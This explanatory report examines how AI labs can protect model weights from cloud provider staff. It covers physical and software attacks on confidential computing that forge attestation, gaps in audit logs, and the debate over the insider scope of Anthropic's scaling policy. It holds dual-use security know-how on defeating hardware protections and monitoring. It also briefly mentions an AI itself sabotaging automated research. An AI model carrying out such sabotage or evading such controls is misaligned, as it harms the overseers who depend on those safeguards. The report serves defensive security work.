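TEE.fail relies on a shortcut in server memory encryption. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic can therefore learn which encrypted patterns correspond to which values. Chuang and colleagues used this to recover secret keys without breaking the encryption.

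| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Physical access | Brief access to the server's motherboard | Access to a memory slot |
| Software access | Control of the host | Control of the host's operating system |
| What the team obtained | Data from protected memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
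| Technologies affected | Intel SGX, which protects individual programs, and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory type | DDR4, the older type | DDR5, the current type |

An attestation key is more valuable than the data on one server. With the key from a genuine Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports for a computer with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation checks while running the workload unprotected, by presenting a report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own.

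The attack didn't require a failure in the GPU's own security. If a lab's key service accepted the false reports, it would send the decryption key for the weights to the wrong machine. The attacker could then decrypt a stolen copy of the weights without reading terabytes from GPU memory.

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms. Asad and Grunseid tested a server with Xeon 6 processors, so their figures show the overhead of a protection that someone with the right access may be able to defeat.

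### Whether technicians are out of scope

AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail because it considers physical attacks outside what SEV-SNP is designed to stop, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also still considers such attacks out of scope.

HD Moore, the security researcher who studied BMCs, was surprised that the chipmakers would say "physical access is somehow out of scope when it's the entire point", according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). KU Leuven names data center maintenance staff as one way an attacker could get to the motherboard.

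*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay from the blockchain research group Flashbots, defends the chipmakers by arguing that most people who deploy the technology know it excludes physical attacks and use cloud companies to keep strangers away from the machines. That is a reasonable defense against outsiders, but it doesn't address repair technicians, who already work inside the data center.

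TEE.fail also takes little time. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of it as a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives 15 minutes, and either would fit within an ordinary repair. The second source calls data center security "the only thing standing between" the equipment and the attestation keys, but considers this a reasonable defense in most cases.

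A technician acting alone would still usually fail, because both attacks also require control of the host's software. At a large cloud company, the people who open servers mostly don't administer hypervisors, so the technician would need a dishonest administrator or a stolen login. At a small GPU provider, one engineer may do both jobs, and a state that can compel the whole company can get both kinds of access. Confidential computing therefore makes theft considerably harder for one dishonest employee, but protects much less against the provider itself.

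### Attacks disclosed in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer physical attack, disclosed in September. An interposer makes the memory ignore selected updates, so the processor reads old data. That data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot tell that it is out of date. The attack interferes with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers and can forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. It requires control of the server as well as the interposer, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

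DDRop is also harder to notice. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and forced the memory to run more slowly, which a provider could have monitored for. The new one is compact, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

Other recent attacks need no physical access, so administrators who never visit the building could use them. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can prevent AMD's protections from starting properly, then read a virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover data from AMD's protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache. Both attacks defeat the part of the design meant to exclude the provider's administrators, so AMD can't dismiss them as out of scope.

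*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan chips derive their attestation keys. Milan was the first generation to support SEV-SNP. Anyone who has a chip's secret can forge its attestation reports, including the firmware version, so a lab should probably refuse to send keys to any Milan server.

Attestation also has a weakness that attackers can exploit without breaking a chip, because it proves what software is running but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with ordinary web encryption. An attacker can divert such a connection to a compromised server without the customer noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation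 to the connection, and none prevented a related attack that relays one machine's proof to another. The problem affected Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

### Proof that a machine is in a known building

Suppose someone buys a genuine Intel server, extracts its attestation key at home and persuades a cloud administrator to redirect a lab's connection to that server. The lab would receive a valid attestation report. Several proposals would let the lab reject the report by checking who controls the server.

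*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) requires a second signature, from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that records how a machine started. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own data centers. The lab checks that the processor's report and the TPM's report come from the same physical machine, so a server in someone's home fails the check. Rezabek and colleagues built this on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. The method doesn't yet work with AMD's attestation, which doesn't record enough about software that loads after startup.

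In their proposal, Rezabek and colleagues explicitly treat the cloud company's data center operation as trusted. They argue that a cloud company would lose more in reputation by attacking its own servers than it could gain. That may be true of the company, but the argument hardly applies to a technician on a three-month agency contract who has no stake in the company's reputation.

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes a simpler check that doesn't need a TPM. Every recent server processor with confidential computing has a unique identifier. The organization that manages the machine signs a certificate for that identifier, and the lab checks that it matches the identifier in the attestation report. The check adds about five milliseconds on Intel processors and also works on AMD's. The organization can revoke a certificate when it sells a server or finds that someone has tampered with it.

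Any organization can issue these certificates, so a lab that keeps its own servers in a colocation facility could inspect and certify them itself. If it rents servers, it could keep a list of the processors it has agreed to use, somewhat like Apple's ledger of Google hardware. But Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines. If a technician extracts the attestation key from a certified server, false reports made with that key will still match the certificate. The organization can revoke the certificate, but only after someone discovers the theft.

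Sakurai also describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several organizations keep a public registry of processors and their locations. Members can visit a site to confirm that a machine is there, and additions to the registry need a majority vote. This makes it harder for one provider to lie about where a server is, but it can't show what a technician does to the server after the visit.

| Proposal | What it stops | Whom the lab still has to trust |
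| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of Cloud | Reports from machines outside the provider's data centers | The provider, including its technicians |
| TEE Anchor | Reports from processors the chosen organization hasn't certified | Everyone with physical access to certified machines |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | False claims about a machine's location | The registry's members, and technicians at the site |
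| Memory encryption that doesn't repeat | Reading secrets from repeated patterns | Anyone who could tamper with memory in other ways |
| The same, with checks that data is current and unaltered | Reading secrets and the known forms of memory tampering | The chipmaker, and anyone able to attack the processor chip itself |

The location proofs are still worth using because they limit physical attacks to people who can enter particular buildings, rather than anyone who can buy a server. But a lab that relies on them has to trust the staff with access to those buildings, whom it might have hoped confidential computing would exclude.

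### Memory encryption that does not repeat

Changing the memory encryption is the only one of these answers that would remove the need to trust technicians. The processor could mix a changing number into each write, so that the same data would be encrypted differently each time. An observer could then no longer match patterns in the encrypted data to values, as TEE.fail requires.

Intel once sold this kind of protection in the original SGX for personal computers, which used encryption that changed with every write and could detect old data. But it protected at most 512 megabytes, and Intel dropped it when it extended SGX to servers with up to a terabyte of protected memory. Such protection requires the processor to store and check extra information for every piece of memory, which takes space and time. De Meulemeester and Wilke say that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned such strong encryption.

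Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to fix current processors with a software update. A provider would have to replace them once better ones existed. Encryption that doesn't repeat wouldn't be enough in the new processors, because DDRop doesn't need to recognize patterns. They would also need a reliable way to check that each piece of data is the latest version.

Another option is to put the memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no slot for an interposer. Accelerators such as the B200 already have their main memory in the package, which partly explains why these attacks target the processor beside them. De Meulemeester and Wilke note that integrated memory is inflexible and limited in size. A provider also couldn't replace a faulty module without replacing the processor.

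The hardware changes announced so far don't solve this problem. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported in November on protection against physical attacks, but that protection appears to be for AMD's Versal programmable chips, not its server processors. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel plans to phase out SGX in favor of TDX and add trusted connections to other devices. Those connections could make confidential training faster, but they don't change how the processor encrypts its memory.

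Until better processors arrive, a provider can make the physical attacks harder by ensuring that nobody has both physical access to servers and administrative rights over the hosts. The lab can also withhold its key from a repaired server until someone who didn't do the repair has inspected the memory slots. A software inventory would probably miss an interposer, because the original memory module is still there and reports its usual serial number. Inspecting 30 repaired servers a day would take ten hours of staff time if two people spent ten minutes on each.

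## Recording and detecting what staff do

Someone who installs a device during a repair, or copies a storage volume remotely, usually leaves traces in several places. The provider holds most of these traces, and a single one rarely proves anything.

### The records and who controls them

The table shows the usual arrangement when a lab rents whole servers. In colocation the lab holds more of the records because it runs more of the tools.

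| Record | What it shows | Who usually holds it | Could provider staff alter it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door and cage entries | Whose badge opened which door, and when | Provider or its landlord | Yes, if they run the badge system |
| Video | Who stood at a rack, and roughly what they did | Provider or its landlord | They could delete it, but a convincing edit is harder |
| Repair tickets | Who approved which work, and for what hours | Provider | Yes, unless the lab signed the ticket or has a copy |
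| Part serial numbers | Which parts are in a server | Provider, though the lab can read many itself | Yes, in the provider's own inventory |
| Tamper seals | Whether someone opened a case | Whoever applied the numbered seals | They could replace a seal, but matching its number is hard |
| Console sessions | What someone typed and saw | Provider | Yes, if they administer the system that stores the recordings |
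| Administrator commands | Changes to servers, storage and networks | Provider for the management plane, lab for its operating systems | Yes, for the management plane |
| Firmware measurements | Fingerprints of the startup software | Lab, if it requests attestation | Not without defeating the hardware's signature |
| Outbound traffic | How much data left, and where it went | Provider at the edge of the network, lab on its own servers | Yes, at the edge |

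NIST's catalog has several controls against altered logs. One is to keep audit records on a different machine from the system being audited. According to STIGViewer's copy of that control, *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*, this means that a break-in to the audited system doesn't also compromise its records. That doesn't help much if the same administrators run both machines. Open Security Architecture lists an optional control for write-once storage and a newer requirement to alert someone when anyone changes or deletes audit records. In a hosted cluster, the best place for a copy of the logs is a system that the lab runs, with new entries arriving within seconds.

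Another option is a tamper-evident log, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who changes entry 500 must then recalculate every later fingerprint, which an administrator who controls the whole log could do. But if the lab receives the latest fingerprint every hour, the recalculated chain won't match the fingerprints the lab already has, so the administrator can secretly rewrite only entries added since the last one it received. The method can't expose an action that the software never recorded.

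Microsoft promised such a ledger in *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, to record its engineers' remote access to systems that hold customer data in Europe. Staff living in Europe would also approve and monitor the access in real time. The ledger's value to a lab depends on whether anyone outside Microsoft can check it.

Video monitoring is harder to use at the highest security levels because cameras can also leak secrets. Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras and microphones from Red Zones, but the ban appears in a rule about conferencing equipment, so it is unclear whether security cameras are exempt. They do require motion detectors inside the zones and sensors at every entry point.

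### What providers show their customers

Google's Access Transparency gives customers a log of what Google's staff do with their data. According to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, an entry includes the resource, the action, the time, the reason, and the person's employer, location and type of job, but not their name. If an AI support agent did the work, the job title is "Support Agent" and the location is blank. An entry marked as a data read means the person had permission to read customer data, but doesn't prove that they read any.

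If the lab asked for help, the log entry gives the support case number, which the lab can check. If Google started the work itself, for example to repair corrupted storage, it withholds its internal ticket number. The lab then has nothing to check the stated reason against, so a dishonest engineer would presumably prefer to give this kind of reason.

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists five situations that produce no entry:

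- The law forbids Google to tell the customer.
- The customer gave the Google employee access through its own permission settings. The customer's ordinary audit log covers this, if it is on.
- The access doesn't target customer data, as when an engineer checks the average record size across many customers.
- The employee sees only names, such as those of projects or virtual machines.
- Google's standard automated systems, running reviewed code, do the work.

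The exception for automation probably matters most to a lab, because Google tries to automate as much maintenance as it can. An engineer who got a harmful program through code review might leave no log entry.

Coverage also varies by product. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists virtual machines, disks and TPUs (Google's own accelerators), but access to data in Vertex AI, its managed AI service, "isn't always logged", according to the same page. Google Cloud logs access to Vertex AI custom training, but not when customers use their own software package (a custom container) to serve a model they trained. A lab might well serve its own model this way.

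Google Cloud's *Access Transparency and Access Approval* describes the logs as "near real-time" without giving a maximum delay. A published sample entry from 2017 reached the logging system about 13 seconds after its timestamp. One old sample doesn't guarantee that other entries will arrive as quickly, so a lab that depends on fast alerts should ask for a maximum delay in its contract.

Microsoft gives customers a log of Customer Lockbox requests, which shows when someone created, approved or refused a request and when one expired. The log covers only the requests, so the lab would need other records to learn what an engineer did after getting access.

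### A drive swap that ran late

Suppose a ticket authorizes a technician to swap a drive in rack 12 between 02:00 and 02:30. A neighboring server in the rack restarted at 02:50, and the door log shows the technician leaving the hall at 03:10.

| Record | What it shows alone | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket | The technician could open one server until 02:30 | Whether the work stopped there |
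| Door log | The technician's badge left 40 minutes late | Where in the hall the technician was |
| Restart | A server went down at 02:50 | Why it went down |

Together, the records show that the technician's badge was in the hall, without a current authorization, when a server next to the authorized one restarted. A lab that rents the servers might see only the restart.

An unrelated fault is possible but unlikely. At the rate Salpekar and colleagues reported, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, the chance that one particular server fails during a given 40 minutes is

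2.3/1,000 × 40/1,440, or about 1 in 16,000

With one neighbor above and one below, the chance is about 1 in 8,000. A site with 30 repairs a day does about 11,000 a year. If one in ten ran 40 minutes late, such a coincidence would happen about once every seven years.

Several other innocent explanations are much more likely:

- The new drive was faulty, the job ran late, and nobody extended the ticket.
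- The technician knocked a cable loose on the neighboring server and stayed to check it.
- Both servers share a power unit, and the work disturbed it.
- Another team had a ticket for the neighboring server or had scheduled an update for 02:50.
- The technician left on time behind a colleague without using the badge, then came back for a forgotten tool.
- The door system's clock is wrong.

The log of the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) may show whether the server lost power or received a command to restart. A loss of power suggests an accident at the rack. If the server received a command, someone should find out which administrator sent it, because the known physical attacks on confidential computing need control of the host as well as access to the hardware. Video, the list of parts carried in and out, and asking the technician can also help establish what happened.

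Before it gets an answer, the lab can withdraw its keys from the neighboring server and treat the server as if someone had opened it. It can do this without accusing anyone. Leaving eight GPUs idle for a day costs $576 at $3 per GPU-hour.

NIST's catalog includes this kind of matching. One of its audit controls, reproduced in *AU*, combines audit records with information from monitoring physical access. The catalog also requires someone to review door logs, but myctrl.tools shows that each organization chooses how often and that FedRAMP adds no minimum. Software could compare every ticket with the door log and the restarts each night if all the systems used the same clock. The lab and the provider would have to share the data, since neither normally holds all of it.

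### Before a repaired server returns to service

NIST requires organizations to check every security control that a repair might have affected, according to FedRAMP's *Maintenance (MA)*. NIST also calls for inspecting technicians' tools for unauthorized changes. After a repair to an AI server, the checks should include an inventory comparison, renewed attestation and a period of quarantine.

The inventory comparison for rack 12 should show that only the drive's serial number has changed. If a network card's serial number has changed too, the server stays out of service until someone explains why. The comparison doesn't detect an added device that doesn't identify itself.

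To renew attestation, the lab sends the server a new random number and asks for a signed report that includes it, so an old report won't pass. A replacement processor or GPU has a new identity, which someone must add to the lab's list of accepted hardware. That step could let in an unapproved machine, so a second person should check the new part against the manufacturer's delivery record. Thiergart and colleagues want attestation checks to continue while the server runs and the results to be kept in a tamper-evident log.

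In quarantine, the server runs test work on an isolated network, without any model weights, while monitoring software looks for unexpected connections. If 30 repaired servers a day each spent 24 hours there, 240 GPUs would be idle at any time, or 0.24% of a 100,000-GPU cluster. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $6.3 million a year. The true cost would be lower because repaired servers already need hours of hardware tests. Quarantine is good at catching careless changes, but a well-designed device could stay inactive until the server is given real work.

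Thiergart and colleagues also call for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Few sites could do that after every repair. If a site instead inspects one repaired server in 20 at random, and the inspection always detects an alteration, someone who alters one server has a 5% chance of getting caught, rising to 40% for someone who alters ten.

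### Limits on outbound traffic

A limit on outbound traffic slows even a theft that nobody has noticed. The time needed to copy a file out is its size divided by the speed of the connection. For a two-terabyte file, that is 16 trillion bits divided by the speed in bits per second.

| Limit on outbound traffic | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
| --- | --- |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
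| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

At 100 gigabits per second, a two-terabyte copy of the weights could be finished before anyone has read the alert. At one megabit per second, it would take half a year, which may still not give defenders enough time. There is no reliable average for how long insiders go undetected, but Ruiz's intrusions at Yahoo went on for about three years. A limit of about 170 kilobits per second would make the copy take that long. A thief might also compress the weights first, so the lab should base the limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful.

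Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if every other defense fails. They haven't chosen a figure for it, and they assume that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. That assumption holds for internal research but not for a popular chatbot. One megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second of plain text, enough for about 600 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. A million such users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that rate someone could send out the weights in under three hours. They suggest sending less, for example by removing a model's reasoning text before an answer leaves the protected area.

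In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary". It expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to copy model weights before being detected. Setting them up had already required the company to learn how data leaves its systems, which it said improved detection.

In a hosted cluster, the limit on outbound bandwidth has to cover every connection out, including the management network and backup links. If the provider's network administrators can raise the limit with a command, it doesn't protect the lab from them. A link that physically can't run faster is safer.

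Limits of this kind don't affect a drive that someone removes, because the data never crosses the network. A technician who takes five minutes to walk out with two terabytes moves data at about 53 gigabits per second. The lab has to rely instead on encryption, drive counts and searches at the exit. Guards also need to know which drives may leave, because under the SL5 draft large transfers of weights between sites travel on encrypted physical media.

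### Insider-threat programs

An insider-threat program combines warning signs from different departments. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes information security, personnel security, physical security, legal and human resources in the program. People at the lowest sensitivity levels get periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, while the organization intensively monitors how SenL-5 custodians use the most sensitive systems. It can suspend someone's access in response to warning signs.

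Human resources belongs on the list because long-running resentment and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime, according to the NIST text that the draft reproduces. With provider staff, the agency may know about the conflict, the provider about the late exit and the lab about the restart. The agency is unlikely to give a technician's personnel file to the lab, and probably shouldn't. The lab could instead ask the provider to say which machines a person recently worked on whenever it suspends that person over a security concern.

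Investigators should be independent of the people who run the systems, as the Ubiquiti case showed. Google Cloud says that its software checks logs of staff access in real time and that its investigators work in security teams separate from engineering and operations.

Anthropic also uses honeypots, which are decoys that no one has a legitimate reason to touch. A fake model-weights file should cause few false alarms, which is useful because malicious insiders are so rare. A decoy on storage run by the provider helps only if the lab gets a record of who opened it.

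### When staff leave or change jobs

NIST requires organizations to disable a departing person's access, but FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* shows that each organization sets its own deadlines for doing so and for outside firms to report that someone has left. FedRAMP sets neither deadline, and it requires automated help with removals only in Class D, the most demanding of the baselines shown.

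Short delays in reporting a dismissal can leave a technician's badge working for days. Suppose an agency dismisses a technician at noon on Friday and tells the provider on Monday. The provider's personnel office notifies the badge office on Tuesday, and the badge office deactivates the badge at noon on Wednesday. Nobody was especially slow, but the badge worked for five days after the dismissal.

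Badges and logins that expire every day unless a supervisor renews them would cut that to a day at most, even if nobody sent the notice. For dismissals, the NIST text that Open Security Architecture reproduces suggests that organizations consider disabling accounts before telling the person. To make that possible, the contract should require the agency to call the provider before it tells the worker.

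When a technician leaves, the provider has to remove their personal account, change any shared BMC or console passwords they knew, and take them off the list of people allowed into the cage. The provider has to take the same care when staff change jobs, because a technician who becomes a hypervisor administrator and keeps the old badge has both the physical access and the administrator privileges that the known physical attacks need.

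### Workers' privacy

Most people in these records have done nothing wrong. Door systems may store fingerprints or eye scans, and a log of every entry can show how long someone spent in the bathroom. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether their monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. Illinois generally requires companies to get written consent before collecting a person's fingerprints or face scans.

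A provider can reduce the intrusion on staff privacy by monitoring the machines more closely than the people. Cameras can point at racks rather than break areas, and software can record every command on a production server without reading anyone's personal messages. The provider should tell staff what it records, and limit and log access to the recordings.

How long to keep the records is harder to settle. Deleting them after 90 days protects workers, but would have erased most of the evidence of Ruiz's three years of intrusions. One compromise is to keep tickets, door entries and administrator commands for several years, and delete video after a few months unless it shows an unexplained visit.

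## What AI labs' security commitments say about provider staff

A lab can log and inspect much of what provider staff do without promising that they can't steal its weights. A lab that does publish a promise may list the attackers it expects to withstand, but it can be unclear where a provider's technician fits. A promise to resist corporate espionage that excludes insiders with access covers a theft by the technician if they count as an outsider working for a rival company, but not if they count as one of the lab's insiders. In 2025, this question led to a public argument about Anthropic's commitments.

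### The wording of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, 2025, set out how the company would handle catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic had to apply a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) once a model might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. With these protections, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

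The attackers in scope were activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excluded state programs that specifically target it, including by compromising an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

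A footnote to "internal employees" divided insiders into two kinds. A basic insider has no standing or temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access to such systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised strong controls against basic insiders and put sophisticated ones out of scope. The distinction depends on access rather than skill, so a skilled hacker without such access still counts as a basic insider.

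Until that day, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision. The policy's changelog gives the reasons. For weapons, Anthropic worried mainly about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It also said the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much. For automated AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI itself.

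The policy did not state whether a provider's staff could count as insiders. A separate clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic therefore couldn't exclude a provider's data center from the commitment entirely, but the clause didn't specify which people there the commitment covered.

### Habryka's argument, premise by premise

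Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. His argument has five premises:

1. Corporate espionage teams are in scope, including any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Those three companies hold the weights of Claude, Anthropic's model, in many ordinary data centers.
3. With a senior executive's support, a team inside one of the companies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
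4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights.
5. The people on the team are not Anthropic's insiders, so the footnote does not exclude them.

One objection to the opening premise is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might be among the ten or so exempt groups. Habryka replied that such a theft wouldn't need new attacks that exploit unknown flaws, and that a list long enough to include these companies would have far more than ten names.

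He inferred the second premise from the many cloud regions in which customers could use Claude. The premise looks sound, because Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed the company's main models as available on Bedrock, Vertex and Azure, the cloud services of the same three companies.

The third premise is more of a guess. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in these halls, or entry records that the provider couldn't alter. Providers usually hold the door logs and video, but Anthropic hasn't published what it negotiated.

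For the fourth premise, Habryka pointed to an Anthropic paper describing what data centers would need to protect a model even from people with physical access to the hardware. He wrote that most of those measures were not yet standard practice. A commenter objected that AWS's Nitro System gives operators no way to log in and that NCC Group had endorsed the design. But NCC Group did not assess physical security, so its review doesn't cover people who can open the server. The attacks on confidential computing described earlier give Habryka some support, because they require access to the hardware and control of the host, and an executive could order staff to provide both.

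Habryka did not claim that anyone had tried this. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. The entrepreneur Max Hodak found even that far-fetched, because a theft would be a felony and the damage to Microsoft would far exceed the gain. Habryka answered with an example. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stolen weights would raise its chance of having it by ten percentage points, and there is a 10% chance of getting caught. The expected gain is

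0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the company's value

On these numbers, the theft would pay only if getting caught cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value. The example leaves out the executives' own risk of prison, which was part of Hodak's point. Habryka replied that Volkswagen executives had committed emissions-test fraud for a smaller gain. He also noted that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams was not limited to teams likely to attempt a theft.

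### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, including its cloud partners', and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights even if their senior executives wanted to. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. The two answers are compatible, because the same protections can apply in every environment without covering people who have access.

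Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such theft while AI had roughly its present abilities. At this stage, he was concerned instead about individuals and small terrorist groups.

He also defended the wider meaning of "insider", citing the definition of insider threats from CISA, the U.S. cybersecurity agency. He argued that people with authorized access are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work, and that a company has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. The wider meaning is common in the security field, and NPSA's definition, for instance, covers contractors and suppliers.

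The text of the policy fits Habryka's reading better. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and in its changelog it justified the exclusion by the small number of employees who could steal a model. Habryka said he had asked between five and 15 people, many with some background in security, and that all of them took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would agree. Karnofsky was not persuaded, but said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the wording.

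### Fifty people or three thousand

The two readings exclude very different numbers of people. Habryka estimated that he and the people he asked had pictured 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders, while Karnofsky's definition would include 2,000 to 3,000. Both figures are estimates, but a larger group is much more likely to include at least one malicious person. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion, that few people could steal a model, is therefore reasonable for the smaller group but much weaker for the larger one.

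Karnofsky rejected the larger figure, saying he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights. He expected the outsiders who fit the definition to be fewer than the insiders at Anthropic. Habryka replied that authorization was irrelevant because theft is unauthorized by definition, and that the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights. A technician may be authorized to open such a system but not to access the files on it.

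Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He had asked around and still wasn't sure why the footnote was worded differently. He guessed that people who could log in to the same machines but weren't authorized to access the weights would find it quite difficult to get them out, but he was not confident.

If only people authorized to access the weights are sophisticated insiders, most provider staff are back in scope, and Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against them. Karnofsky accepted this and included partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but have no authorized access to the weights. The two men now disagreed about whether Anthropic met the standard against these employees. Karnofsky's impression was that it did, but he added that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know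 all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic met the standard, and the exchange ended soon afterward.

They never established who at the three companies is authorized to access the weights. Habryka last estimated that hundreds of outsiders, or perhaps only tens, had both opportunity and motive. Anthropic did not publish evidence that its protections hold against someone with physical access to the hardware. Karnofsky made clear that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident, but it hasn't promised to be able to prevent one.

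### Three people at a provider

Three examples from a provider's staff show how much depends on how a commitment is read: a technician with a key to the server cage, a site reliability engineer who has no standing access but can request just-in-time access to the hosts, and an executive who can order either of them to act.

| Person | If provider staff are insiders and any access counts | If only Anthropic's own people are insiders | If insiders with authorized access to the weights are the only ones excluded |
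| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technician with a cage key | Out of scope | In scope when working for a rival company or a criminal group | In scope |
| Reliability engineer who can request access | Out of scope | In scope when working for a rival company or a criminal group | Depends on whether the access extends to the weights |
| Executive who can order either | Probably out of scope | In scope as corporate espionage | Depends on whether the executive is authorized |

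If a state recruits a technician, cloud administrator or contractor to attack Anthropic in particular, the theft is out of scope in every case, because Anthropic separately excluded state programs that target it specifically.

The technician is the hardest to classify from the footnote alone, because a cage key gives access to the rack but not the operating system, and Anthropic didn't specify whether "access" includes physical access. The middle column also doesn't cover a technician who steals a server out of a private grudge, because that person isn't acting for any of the outside groups on Anthropic's list.

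The reliability engineer fits the definition of a sophisticated insider almost exactly, because the definition includes people who "can request time-limited access". A provider that replaces standing accounts with just-in-time access makes theft harder, but under the widest reading, the security commitment still doesn't cover theft by its engineers.

Under the widest reading, the promise would protect the weights against a cleaner who can't get near the racks, but not against an executive who could order everyone else to cooperate, even if that executive has never touched a server. It would also protect the weights against spies from a carmaker but not against spies from the companies that hold them. Habryka made a similar point by asking what Toyota would do with the weights.

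Criminals who buy or steal an insider's access make the division even harder to draw. A commenter on Habryka's post doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organized cybercrime if insiders with access were out of scope, because criminals often get in by hacking an insider. In the C&M Software theft, for example, a criminal group, which would have been in scope, used a worker's login. Anthropic did not explain in its policy whether such an attack should count as the group's or the worker's.

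### Anthropic's policy and risk reports in 2026

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to clarifying unintended ambiguities in the next update. Instead, it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, doesn't list attackers, define basic or sophisticated insiders, or mention provider staff. It also has no equivalent of the 2025 clause about partners' environments. In it, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections and publishing regular Risk Reports on how they work.

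Anthropic's new policy discusses insiders in its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The policy recommends that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to argue that even the insiders with the most access couldn't do catastrophic harm. The recommended limits apply to the developer's employees and contractors, including its chief executive. Anthropic doesn't specify whether "contractors" includes the people who repair its rented servers.

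At the same stage, Anthropic also recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, but says companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". This exception is relevant to the executive in the table. Google and Microsoft both develop AI and host Claude, so if such a regime covered them, a lab following this advice could choose not to defend its weights against the companies Habryka was worried about. That might be reasonable for a company's official conduct, but it would offer no reassurance about a technician who disobeys the company.

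Anthropic's list of attackers is now, in effect, in its Risk Reports. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic kept corporate espionage in scope and sophisticated insiders out, and repeated its 2025 definition without stating whether a provider's staff are insiders. In 2025 it had argued that the danger did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders, but in 2026 it wrote that defending against them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The newer explanation is franker and more useful to a lab's customers and regulators, who can learn from it that the protection is missing.

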